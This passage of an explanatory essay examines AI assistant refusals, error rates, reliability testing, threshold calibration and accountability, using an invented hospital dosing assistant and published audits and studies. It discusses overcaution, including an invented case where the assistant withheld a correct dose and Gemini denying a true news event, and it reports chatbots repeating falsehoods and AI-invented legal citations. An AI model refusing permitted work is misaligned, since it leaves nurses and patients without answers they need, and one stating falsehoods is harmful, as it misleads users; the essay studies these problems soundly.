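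NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff" because chatbots that search the web answer more questions but also pick up more falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that answering more and searching the web made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts. In the July audit, the chatbots refused much less than in August 2024 and still had a lower error rate among answers, which is a reason to doubt that the tradeoff is fixed. The results vary a lot from month to month, so comparing one August with another may exaggerate the trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share of false claims at just over 28% in January 2026.

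The EBU and BBC study found equally few refusals. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists reviewed 2,709 responses to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 20% of responses had significant accuracy problems.

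Yet in the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The assistants refused less often and gave better answers, although the BBC had used different versions of some products in the earlier study.

More selective refusals could have helped, because the problems were concentrated in certain questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An assistant could answer the World Cup question and give a dated estimate, or no figure, for the earthquake. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation instead of simply saying "we don't know".

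But caution can lead a system to reject a true premise. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. Developers who train a system to challenge false premises should also test it on true premises that sound surprising.

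A smaller test from July 2026 covers some of the same assistants as EBU (2025) and compares them with ordinary web search, which users would likely turn to instead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

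NPR counted a web search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to search engines, since a user might still click on a bad link. Even so, chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than search results did. On these questions, a chatbot that refused to answer would on average have sent its users to a worse source.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. This refusal leaves users with the links, which are more reliable on average. Google objected that the test questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

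Refusal counts can also mislead if the test does not record what the refusals contain. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) gave each of three voice assistants 60 prompts about false claims. Gemini Live repeated the claim 14 times, ChatGPT Voice 13 times and Alexa+ never. The article describes Alexa+ as declining every time, but also says it often explained why the claim was false, which is a useful answer. A third of the prompts asked for a script presenting the falsehood as true, and declining those is a policy refusal.

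### GOV.UK Chat

The GOV.UK Chat pilots tested a more cautious system with the public. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the responses to 1,338 questions within the system's scope. At the reported answer rate of 88%, about 160 of those would have gone unanswered. Government Digital Service gives no figures for how many of the unanswered questions the guidance could have answered, or what people did next, so the pilots do not show how much these refusals reduced the system's usefulness.

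Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors often marked answers as inaccurate because they covered only part of the question. The system gives partial answers by design, and a partial answer may be exactly what the user needs, so the score is hard to interpret.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the system useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from the 45 survey responses the team analysed in the app study, so they are rough. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction increased when the team simulated faster ones. More checking can therefore lower satisfaction slightly by slowing the system down, even when it answers. After the soft launch in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot.

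Some participants said the chatbot had saved them a call to a government helpline, so many people it refuses to answer probably call one instead. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot is part of a wider plan to reduce demand on those helplines. If the government cut helpline staff as a result, callers would wait longer, including those the chatbot had refused to answer.

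The same article describes tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which found some answers that should have been more cautious. The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise when asked about giving a house to a sister, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the owner may owe tax. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment, although this depends on their total taxable income. Asking about other income would have been better than giving that answer or refusing. The group found the chatbot less reliable on tax than the 90% figure suggests, but it tested a limited number of questions and gave no rate of its own.

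### What people do after a refusal

Researchers often use simulations to estimate the benefit of handing decisions to people. They substitute decisions that people made without AI wherever the system would have refused. CoDoC, a 2023 system from Google researchers and colleagues, learns when to rely on an AI reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. Its developers evaluated it this way, using past cases and clinicians' recorded opinions. Such simulations assume that people decide the same way after a refusal as they do without AI.

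Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients, then used a model that estimated how likely each condition was for the other six. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

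The table covers the decisions for which the second group saw no prediction, and the same kind of decision in the other conditions.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI with all predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI with wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A simulation would have predicted that withholding the incorrect predictions would restore accuracy to 62%, a gain of 12 percentage points, but the actual gain was 5 points. The remaining shortfall from 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. That rise matters because missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

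Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, or may have focused on the conditions that did have a prediction. A clear explanation was apparently not enough. After the three cases without AI and before the six with it, everyone in that group had to confirm that when the model deferred, its withheld prediction could be either positive or negative.

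Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, while the others missed 13 points more. Training might help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to decide without knowing the diagnoses and would miss some wrong predictions, so its benefit could be smaller.

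Bondi and colleagues found that people were more accurate when told that an AI had deferred to them. Their 198 online participants each judged 80 difficult wildlife photographs, and were right 61.9% of the time when told only about the deferral and 58.4% when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Seeing the model's prediction made participants less accurate overall. On photographs the model had got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

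Deferral messages may have had opposite effects because the tasks differed. Participants in the wildlife study answered one yes-or-no question per photograph, while the clinicians saw some of the model's predictions and had to fill in the rest. The participants' expertise also differed, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or users.

Neither experiment used a language model. The chatbot audits did, but they recorded only the replies, not what users did next. The percentages from the experiments should not be applied to a hospital assistant, whose users can rephrase a question or read the passages it found. The finding most likely to apply is that people may decide differently after a refusal than they do without AI. The hospital should therefore measure the fall-back error rate among nurses who have just seen a refusal.

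People probably also tend to follow a wrong draft, as they do a wrong prediction, since a fluent draft can be at least as persuasive as a one-line label. The assistant should not show a withheld draft below its refusal, even with a warning.

The clinicians' results are most relevant to partial answers. If the assistant gives a dose without saying that it failed to check for interactions, a nurse may assume there are none. The answer should list what remains unchecked. The clinicians missed treatments even after confirming that they understood the message, so the hospital also needs to test whether nurses follow up on the listed items.

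## Reliability: whether performance holds across time and conditions

An error rate of 2% and a coverage of 70% come from one test of one version of the software. Nurses will use the assistant for years, on other questions and after many updates. Reliability is whether it keeps performing as required throughout that time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any claim of reliability needs clear evidence. They count a justified refusal as a success, because refusing is part of what such a system is for.

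Several other properties are easy to mistake for reliability. *Repeatability* means that the same question gets the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. *Robustness* means performance holds up when the input or the conditions change, for example when the nurse makes a typing error. *Availability* is the share of time the system is working. An assistant that crashes every night can still have an excellent error rate, because the error rate covers only the answers it gives. During an outage, the pharmacist gets every question instead of the 30% that version B refuses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that for air traffic control, frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than rare long ones.

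### Passing a test once

Suppose pharmacists test two assistants, and each answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The steady assistant gets the same 100 questions wrong every time, while the erratic one has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong on any attempt. The pharmacists can't tell them apart from a single test. If they run the test five times, the steady assistant answers 900 questions correctly in all five runs, but the erratic one does so for only about 590 (1,000 × 0.9⁵). The pharmacists can make the steady assistant refuse the 100 questions it gets wrong. The erratic one has no fixed set of questions to refuse, because it may give a nurse the right dose on Monday and a wrong answer to the same question on Tuesday.

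Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a consistency score:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here T is the number of tasks and p<sub>t</sub> is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. The steady assistant scores 1 and the erratic one about 0.64.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service and on general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times, and consistency was low for all of them. Results varied between attempts even where the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness, because rounding and server load also affect what a model writes. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks.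 The models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

Neither benchmark resembles looking up a dose. The consistency score also depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest, because a system that succeeds in 98% of its attempts cannot score below 0.92. Still, repeating and rewording each question adds little work to any test.

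ISO/IEC (2025) are drafting 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft defines *stability* as unchanged output under specified changes to the input. In one example, testers swap neighbouring characters at random, to imitate typing errors, and check whether the output changes. In a dosing question, swapping the digits in "45 kg" gives "54 kg" and changes the correct dose from 2.7 g to 4 g. An assistant that still answered 2.7 g would be stable but wrong, so the test needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that should not.

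The draft requires testers to set the pass mark beforehand, such as the largest acceptable drop in performance. Under the draft, an organisation can also achieve robustness by handing control to a person when the system detects unusual input. In that case, the detection also needs testing. The pharmacists could count how many garbled questions lead to a wrong answer and how many to a refusal or a request for clarification.

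### What 14 errors in 700 answers show

Version B made 14 errors in 700 answers, an observed error rate of 2%, but another 700 answers might contain 9 errors, or 20. The true rate is the error rate over a very long run of similar questions. The one-sided 95% upper limit, about 3.1% here, is the highest true rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 14 or fewer errors. The test is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 3.1%, but it does not show that the rate is 2% or less. To show that with 700 answers, Version B could make at most 7 errors.

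Stricter targets need far more questions. If the assistant makes no errors in n answers, the upper limit p satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show that the system makes at most 1 error in 1,000 answers, the pharmacists need 2,995 answers without an error, which takes about 4,280 questions if the system answers 70% of them. If one answer is wrong, they need about 4,740 answers in total. Even a good system, with half the permitted error rate, would fail the error-free test 78% of the time.

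These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of real use. Asking 300 questions ten times each does not produce 3,000 independent answers. Error rates are also less certain for small groups. Only 50 of version B's answers concerned adults under 50 kg, and even if all 50 had been right, the upper limit on that group's error rate would have been 5.8%.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

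If the pharmacists choose the confidence threshold and measure the error rate on the same questions, the measured rate will probably be too low, because they will tend to pick a threshold that happened to produce few errors on those questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that accounts for this bias.

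1. Choose a target error rate, a list of K candidate thresholds, and a risk δ of ending up with a threshold that misses the target.
2. Collect a *calibration set* of questions like those the assistant will face, and grade the draft answer to each.
3. For each candidate, count the drafts it would release and the errors among them, then compute an upper limit on the true error rate. Each limit may be too low with a probability of at most δ/K, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ.
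4. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is no higher than the target. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

The table applies this to the invented results for the hospital assistant, with δ = 5% and six candidates. For comparison, it also gives the limits calculated without dividing δ by six.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit using δ | Upper limit using δ/6 |
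|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.60% | 1.54% | 2.04% |
| 600 | 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% | 2.46% |
| 700 | 14 | 2.00% | 3.11% | 3.66% |
| 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 5.05% | 5.68% |
| 900 | 56 | 6.22% | 7.71% | 8.42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.00% | 11.70% | 12.50% |

With a target of 2%, no threshold passes. If the pharmacists graded 2,000 questions and found the same error rates, the threshold with 60% coverage would pass, with an upper limit of 1.92%. If the true error rate at Version B's own threshold is 2%, that threshold would almost certainly fail however many questions they graded, because the upper limit is nearly always above the true rate, so a system is unlikely to pass unless its true error rate is below the target.

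*Fixed-sequence testing* uses the same data more efficiently. The pharmacists test the thresholds from strictest to most permissive, use the full δ each time and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. In the table, the thresholds for 500 and 600 answers pass and the one for 700 fails, so the assistant would answer 60% of questions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, and its weakness showed in one run, where the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence although later ones would have passed. This can happen because very strict thresholds release few answers, which makes their upper limits high.

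Dong and Shinnou tested their own method on seven open models, splitting two question sets at random 100 times. With a target error rate of 10% and an exact upper limit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 77% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and got 9.2% of those wrong, compared with 21% when it answered every question. With a 5% target, it answered 57% and got 4.3% of those wrong.

Dong and Shinnou's proof does not quite cover their experiments. It requires thresholds fixed in advance and the stricter level δ/K, but the experiments tried every calibration score as a threshold and used δ. They describe the procedure as fixed-sequence testing, but their published algorithm continues testing after a failure.

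With the weaker model Vicuna-13B, calibration found no threshold for a 5% error target in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. The proved guarantee allows some results like this because it counts a run that finds no threshold as a success. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier how many calibration attempts failed before the one it reports.

*Conformal risk control* is an alternative that limits average risk. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new question. An average of 2% across many hospitals could mean 1% in half of them and 3% in the rest. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee suits a single hospital better because it limits the chance that this hospital's threshold misses the target.

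Conformal risk control also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all questions that the assistant answers wrongly behaves like this, and the method accepts a threshold if

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{\text{questions} + 1} \leq \text{target}$$

Version B passes at a 2% target (15/1,001 = 1.5%), but an assistant that refused every question would pass too. The error rate among the answers given can rise as the threshold gets stricter, because the threshold may remove right answers and leave wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the method can fail almost completely for losses that can either rise or fall with a stricter threshold.

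Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, study an attempt to get round this. The method keeps a running total, adding 1 − α for each wrong answer and subtracting α for each right one, where α is the target error rate. If the expected total is zero or less, the error rate among answers meets the target. At a 2% target, it takes 49 right answers to offset one wrong one. But the total can still rise and fall as the threshold changes, and Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable exceeds the target error rate. They therefore start from a threshold already known to be safe, with some margin, and search only a short way beyond it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives the general principle behind this, which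 is that the guarantee can hold if leaving out one calibration example makes little difference to the loss.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which means that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, with the same mix of easy and hard ones. In version B's test, 7% of the answers concerned adults under 50 kg, and 20% of those answers were wrong, compared with 0.6% of the rest. If the hospital opened a ward for frail older people and the share of answers about these lighter patients rose to 20%, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to about 4.5%, with no change to the software or the guideline.

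*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) reports this effect in an accept-or-reject clinical verification task. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed and varied the share of cases in the reject class from 5% to 50%. At every mix, at least one of the 11 models exceeded the 5% target, and the worst result was 9.5%. With separate thresholds for the two classes, every model stayed below 4%. Separate thresholds work only while the cases within each class stay the same, so they would not protect a hospital against a new kind of question.

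Saeed and colleagues tested bigger changes by calibrating two small open models and then running them in nine altered settings, including new subjects, different class frequencies and reworded answer options. With three training runs, each model had 27 tests. When the confidence score was the highest probability given to any option, the smaller model exceeded a 10% target in 15 of its 27 tests. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced this to 5.

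When the model sorted bank customers' requests into 77 categories, it was wrong at least 30% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, so no choice of confidence threshold could fix the problem. With a target error rate of 5%, the full system never exceeded the target, but only because it found no usable threshold in most runs and refused nearly everything.

A change in the model's settings can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines sets of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They did so when the model was used with the same settings as in calibration. When the numerical precision or the amount of randomness differed, the share of sets that included the right answer fell to 64% on average on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, and to 51% in the worst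 case. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that replacing the underlying model can invalidate a calibration even if the questions stay the same.

Some thresholds transfer to new data. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, reports that when its omission thresholds were moved between datasets, results stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been performing well below the target before the move, and this margin absorbed much of the change. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports error rates broadly near their targets after a move from one factual writing benchmark to another. A hospital could create a similar margin by calibrating for a 1% error rate when it needs 2%. The system would then refuse more often, and the hospital can't know beforehand how much of the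 margin a new ward will use up.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some failures, even 1 in 1,000 is far too many. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what testing can say about such a target. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

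$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years to produce the first failure.

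Repairing faults as they appear removes the common ones early but leaves the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the system has to build up again afterwards.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. The hospital assistant does not seem to qualify. A computer can put thousands of questions to it overnight, but someone has to grade the answers. Showing an error rate below one in a million takes about 3 million answers without an error. Grading them at a minute each would take a pharmacist 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. An AI grader would be quicker, but its error rate would be far higher than one in a million. Littlewood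 and Strigini make a similar point about simulation in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Simulation allows many more tests but leaves doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the common belief that they had set a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

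Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply reasoning from aircraft engineering to AI. Aircraft engineers test a design and also study it until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident of this, n hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of another 10n hours without failure. They can then *bootstrap*, using 10,000 hours of testing to justify 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and experience from that year to justify the next.

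Bloomfield and Rushby cite Koopman's objection to bootstrapping that starts from test results alone, without this prior confidence, and agree with it. They also accept that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable.

They think the necessary prior confidence cannot be achieved for AI, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect how it works in enough detail. They therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler *guards* that engineers can check by conventional means. In the hospital, a short program could block any paracetamol dose above the limit for the patient's weight, however often the language model gets the dose wrong.

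A guard may itself need AI to recognise the situation it is in. If a language model extracts the drug and the weight from the nurse's question, a misreading can make both the assistant and the guard fail. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem for self-driving cars, where a guard also has to recognise other vehicles. The hospital therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of the model and the guard to estimate how often both will fail, just as it could not with two checkers that share a weakness. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. The guard would be more independent if it read the weight directly from the patient's record.

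In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that uncertainty about failures from design faults exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that probability is the natural way to argue about it. They are responding to some engineers who, they report, regard failure probabilities for design faults as an invitation to self-delusion. I think Littlewood and Strigini are right, provided the numbers come with the assumptions behind them.

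Most of the assistant's answers don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that direct testing might be feasible for failure rates of around 1 in 1,000, though this is demanding because testers must sample real use accurately and judge every result correctly. The hospital can test the assistant's overall error rate at that level, but it can't establish by testing alone that fatal overdoses are extremely rare, so it should concentrate its guards on preventing them.

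### Model updates, old documents and drift

Pan and colleagues say that evidence from a test expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

A new model may be more accurate and still need a different threshold, because its confidence scores may not be comparable to the old model's. The hospital should keep the old version until the new one has passed the whole test with its own threshold. Saeed and colleagues automated a similar rule, which accepted an update only if it clearly improved results on new questions and lowered them by no more than 5 percentage points on old ones. The rule blocks useless updates, but it was too strict with the larger of their two models, where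 accuracy ended up 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with simpler methods. ISO/IEC's draft recommends a new assessment even when only the hardware or its numerical precision changes.

A change to the source documents can make the test out of date. Suppose the hospital lowers the paracetamol limit for lighter adults from 60 to 50 mg per kilogram. The right answer for a 45 kg patient is then 2.25 g. If nobody removes the old guideline or corrects the reference answers, the assistant will keep giving 2.7 g and the test will keep marking it correct. Each reference answer should therefore include the version of the guideline it depends on, so that a new version prompts a review.

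*Drift* is a change over time in the questions or in how well the system handles them. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during use and check it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The pharmacists could rerun a fixed set of questions every night to detect changes in the software or the documents. To detect changes in what nurses ask, they also need to grade a random sample of real answers.

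Grading a sample can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the pharmacists grade 100 answers a week and investigate if 6 or more are wrong. At a true error rate of 2%, they would have a false alarm about once every 64 weeks. If the rate doubled to 4%, they would have only a 21% chance of catching it each week and would take nearly five weeks on average to notice. Adding up the results over several weeks would help them notice sooner.

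The hospital can also track signals that don't require grading answers, such as the refusal rate. If the assistant receives 1,000 questions a week, a rise in refusals from 30% to 35% is unlikely to be due to chance. Confidence scores are a less dependable signal. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, detectors based on confidence missed changes in how often each answer was the right one, while a simple comparison of how often the model chose each answer detected 95% to 99% of them. The hospital could similarly track which drugs and patient groups appear in the assistant's answers.

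Graded answers are still necessary, because a failing system can look normal. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models that predict kidney disease and output a set of possible results, which should include the right one 90% of the time. In a different patient population, the share of sets that did so fell from 97% to about 22%. Two of the models still gave a single prediction for nearly every patient, and roughly three-quarters of those predictions were wrong.

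The hospital also needs to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Raising the threshold works only if right answers still get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, which may not be true for an unfamiliar kind of question. It is safer to send all questions of the affected type to the pharmacist until a new test is complete, and to make sure the pharmacist has time to answer them.

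## Accountability: who must answer for an output or a refusal

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes give a wrong dose or withhold a correct one. Someone then has to explain why to people who can do something about the error.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. In the hospital, the actor might be the chief pharmacist who approved the assistant's confidence threshold, and the forum might be a medicines safety committee that can question her and suspend the assistant.

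Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Other scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. For Bovens, the sanction doesn't have to be imposed, and it can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum may also leave enforcement to others, as ombudsmen often do. A committee that can only "note" a report is therefore a weak forum unless the hospital's board acts on the committee's findings.

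*Responsibility* often means a duty to carry out a task. A nurse is responsible for giving a medicine whether or not anyone asks her about it later. *Legal liability* is a duty that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation or to stop doing something, but an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. *Transparency* makes information available, but Bovens points out that a specific forum will not necessarily examine that information. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct how an output was produced.

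A hospital could log every question, score and refusal for two years and still have no accountability, if nobody has to explain what happened and no committee can demand an explanation. The log might show 40 late doses after refusals, while the supplier, the pharmacists and the ward managers each assume that reading it is someone else's job. GOV.UK Chat comes closer to Bovens's definition because it has stored records, a senior responsible owner and a forum, Parliament, where ministers answer questions about it.

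### What the record must contain

A person who has to explain an answer or a refusal needs a record of it. The hospital assistant's record should contain at least these items:

| Item | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question, any clarification and the patient data the system read | Whether the system misread the question or lacked a detail |
| The passages found and the version of each document | Whether the search found the guideline then in force |
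| The draft, even if withheld, and the text the nurse saw | Whether the gate withheld a correct answer |
| The link from each claim to its passage, with the checker's label | Whether the evidence supported the claim |
| The confidence score and the threshold at that moment | Whether the threshold caused the refusal |
| The versions and settings of the model, search and checker | Whether an update changed the result |
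| The reviewer's name, the time taken and any changes | Whether the review was a real check |
| Who approved the threshold, when and for what reasons | Who has to justify it |
| The hand-off, the time of the reply and what the nurse then did | What the refusal cost |

In an invented case, a nurse asks about paracetamol for a 45 kg patient at 02:10. The record shows that the system drafted a correct, fully supported answer of 2.7 g but withheld it because its score of 0.87 was below the threshold of 0.90. The system passed the question to the on-call pharmacist, and the nurse received a reply at 03:05. The documents, search and checker all worked, so the threshold caused an over-refusal. The committee can ask the chief pharmacist why the night threshold is 0.90 when a reply takes almost an hour. If the record contained only "refused: low confidence", the committee could not tell this case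 from one in which the guideline was missing.

The committee needs the original record because models can give different answers to the same question, so asking again may not reproduce the output. The committee also cannot rely on the model's explanation of its own refusal, which is newly generated text and may not match what the gate did. The records contain health data, so the hospital also has to limit who can read them. Statutory logging duties and a draft logging standard cover some of the recorded items, but a hospital would need most of them for its own inquiries anyway.

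### Does a signature make someone accountable?

Many organisations have a professional approve each output and treat that person as accountable for it. This gives those seeking an explanation someone to question, but the professional can justify the output only if they had the time, competence and access to evidence needed to check it, and the power to overrule the system.

If a pharmacist has to approve all 700 of version B's answers in a seven-hour shift, she has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to read an answer, but rarely enough to open the guideline and the patient's record. She also needs to know how the assistant tends to fail, see the passages as well as the score, and be able to reject an answer without a manager complaining about the delay. The record of her decisions can show whether the review works. Version B makes 14 errors in 700 answers, so a reviewer who approves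 all 700 has missed all 14.

People also defer to machines even when they have better evidence in front of them, a tendency called *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with fully reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

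Competence only partly protects reviewers from an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians also made worse treatment decisions when shown wrong AI predictions than when they had no AI.

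No patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments. A pharmacist with a real patient might check answers more carefully, or less carefully after seeing 600 correct ones in a row.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from automation bias if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So it matters what the hospital asks the pharmacist to justify, because she has little reason to open the guideline if her manager only asks about the backlog.

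### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People still think the operator is in control, although automation has taken over much of it. After an accident, they look for the operator's mistake, and the technology and its makers keep their reputation.

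One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The disconnection was in effect a refusal that handed control to pilots who had seconds to work out what was happening. A pharmacist who gets only the hard questions, at night and without the passages the system found, faces a milder version of the same problem.

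Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen accidents, which cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. An operator who had limited control may still have made a serious mistake. Some people who rely on AI could have prevented the error easily, such as a lawyer who could have looked up a cited case in minutes. Calling that lawyer a crumple zone would excuse carelessness. Excusing reviewers too readily might also make them less careful, if Skitka and colleagues' result holds outside the laboratory.

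The four conditions help separate these situations. A pharmacist who has 36 seconds to check each answer is a moral crumple zone, because she would take the blame for errors she had little chance to catch. If she had ten minutes and the guideline open, she should answer for what she approved.

According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware recently imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of three lawyers who broke professional rules through a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge did not sanction the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Either the late receipt or his acceptance of responsibility may have helped him.

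### Court decisions on false answers

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai (2026) reviews four hallucination cases, two from China and one each from Germany and the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether the law requires providers to eliminate hallucinations or only to take reasonable steps against them, and about how much weight to give a warning.

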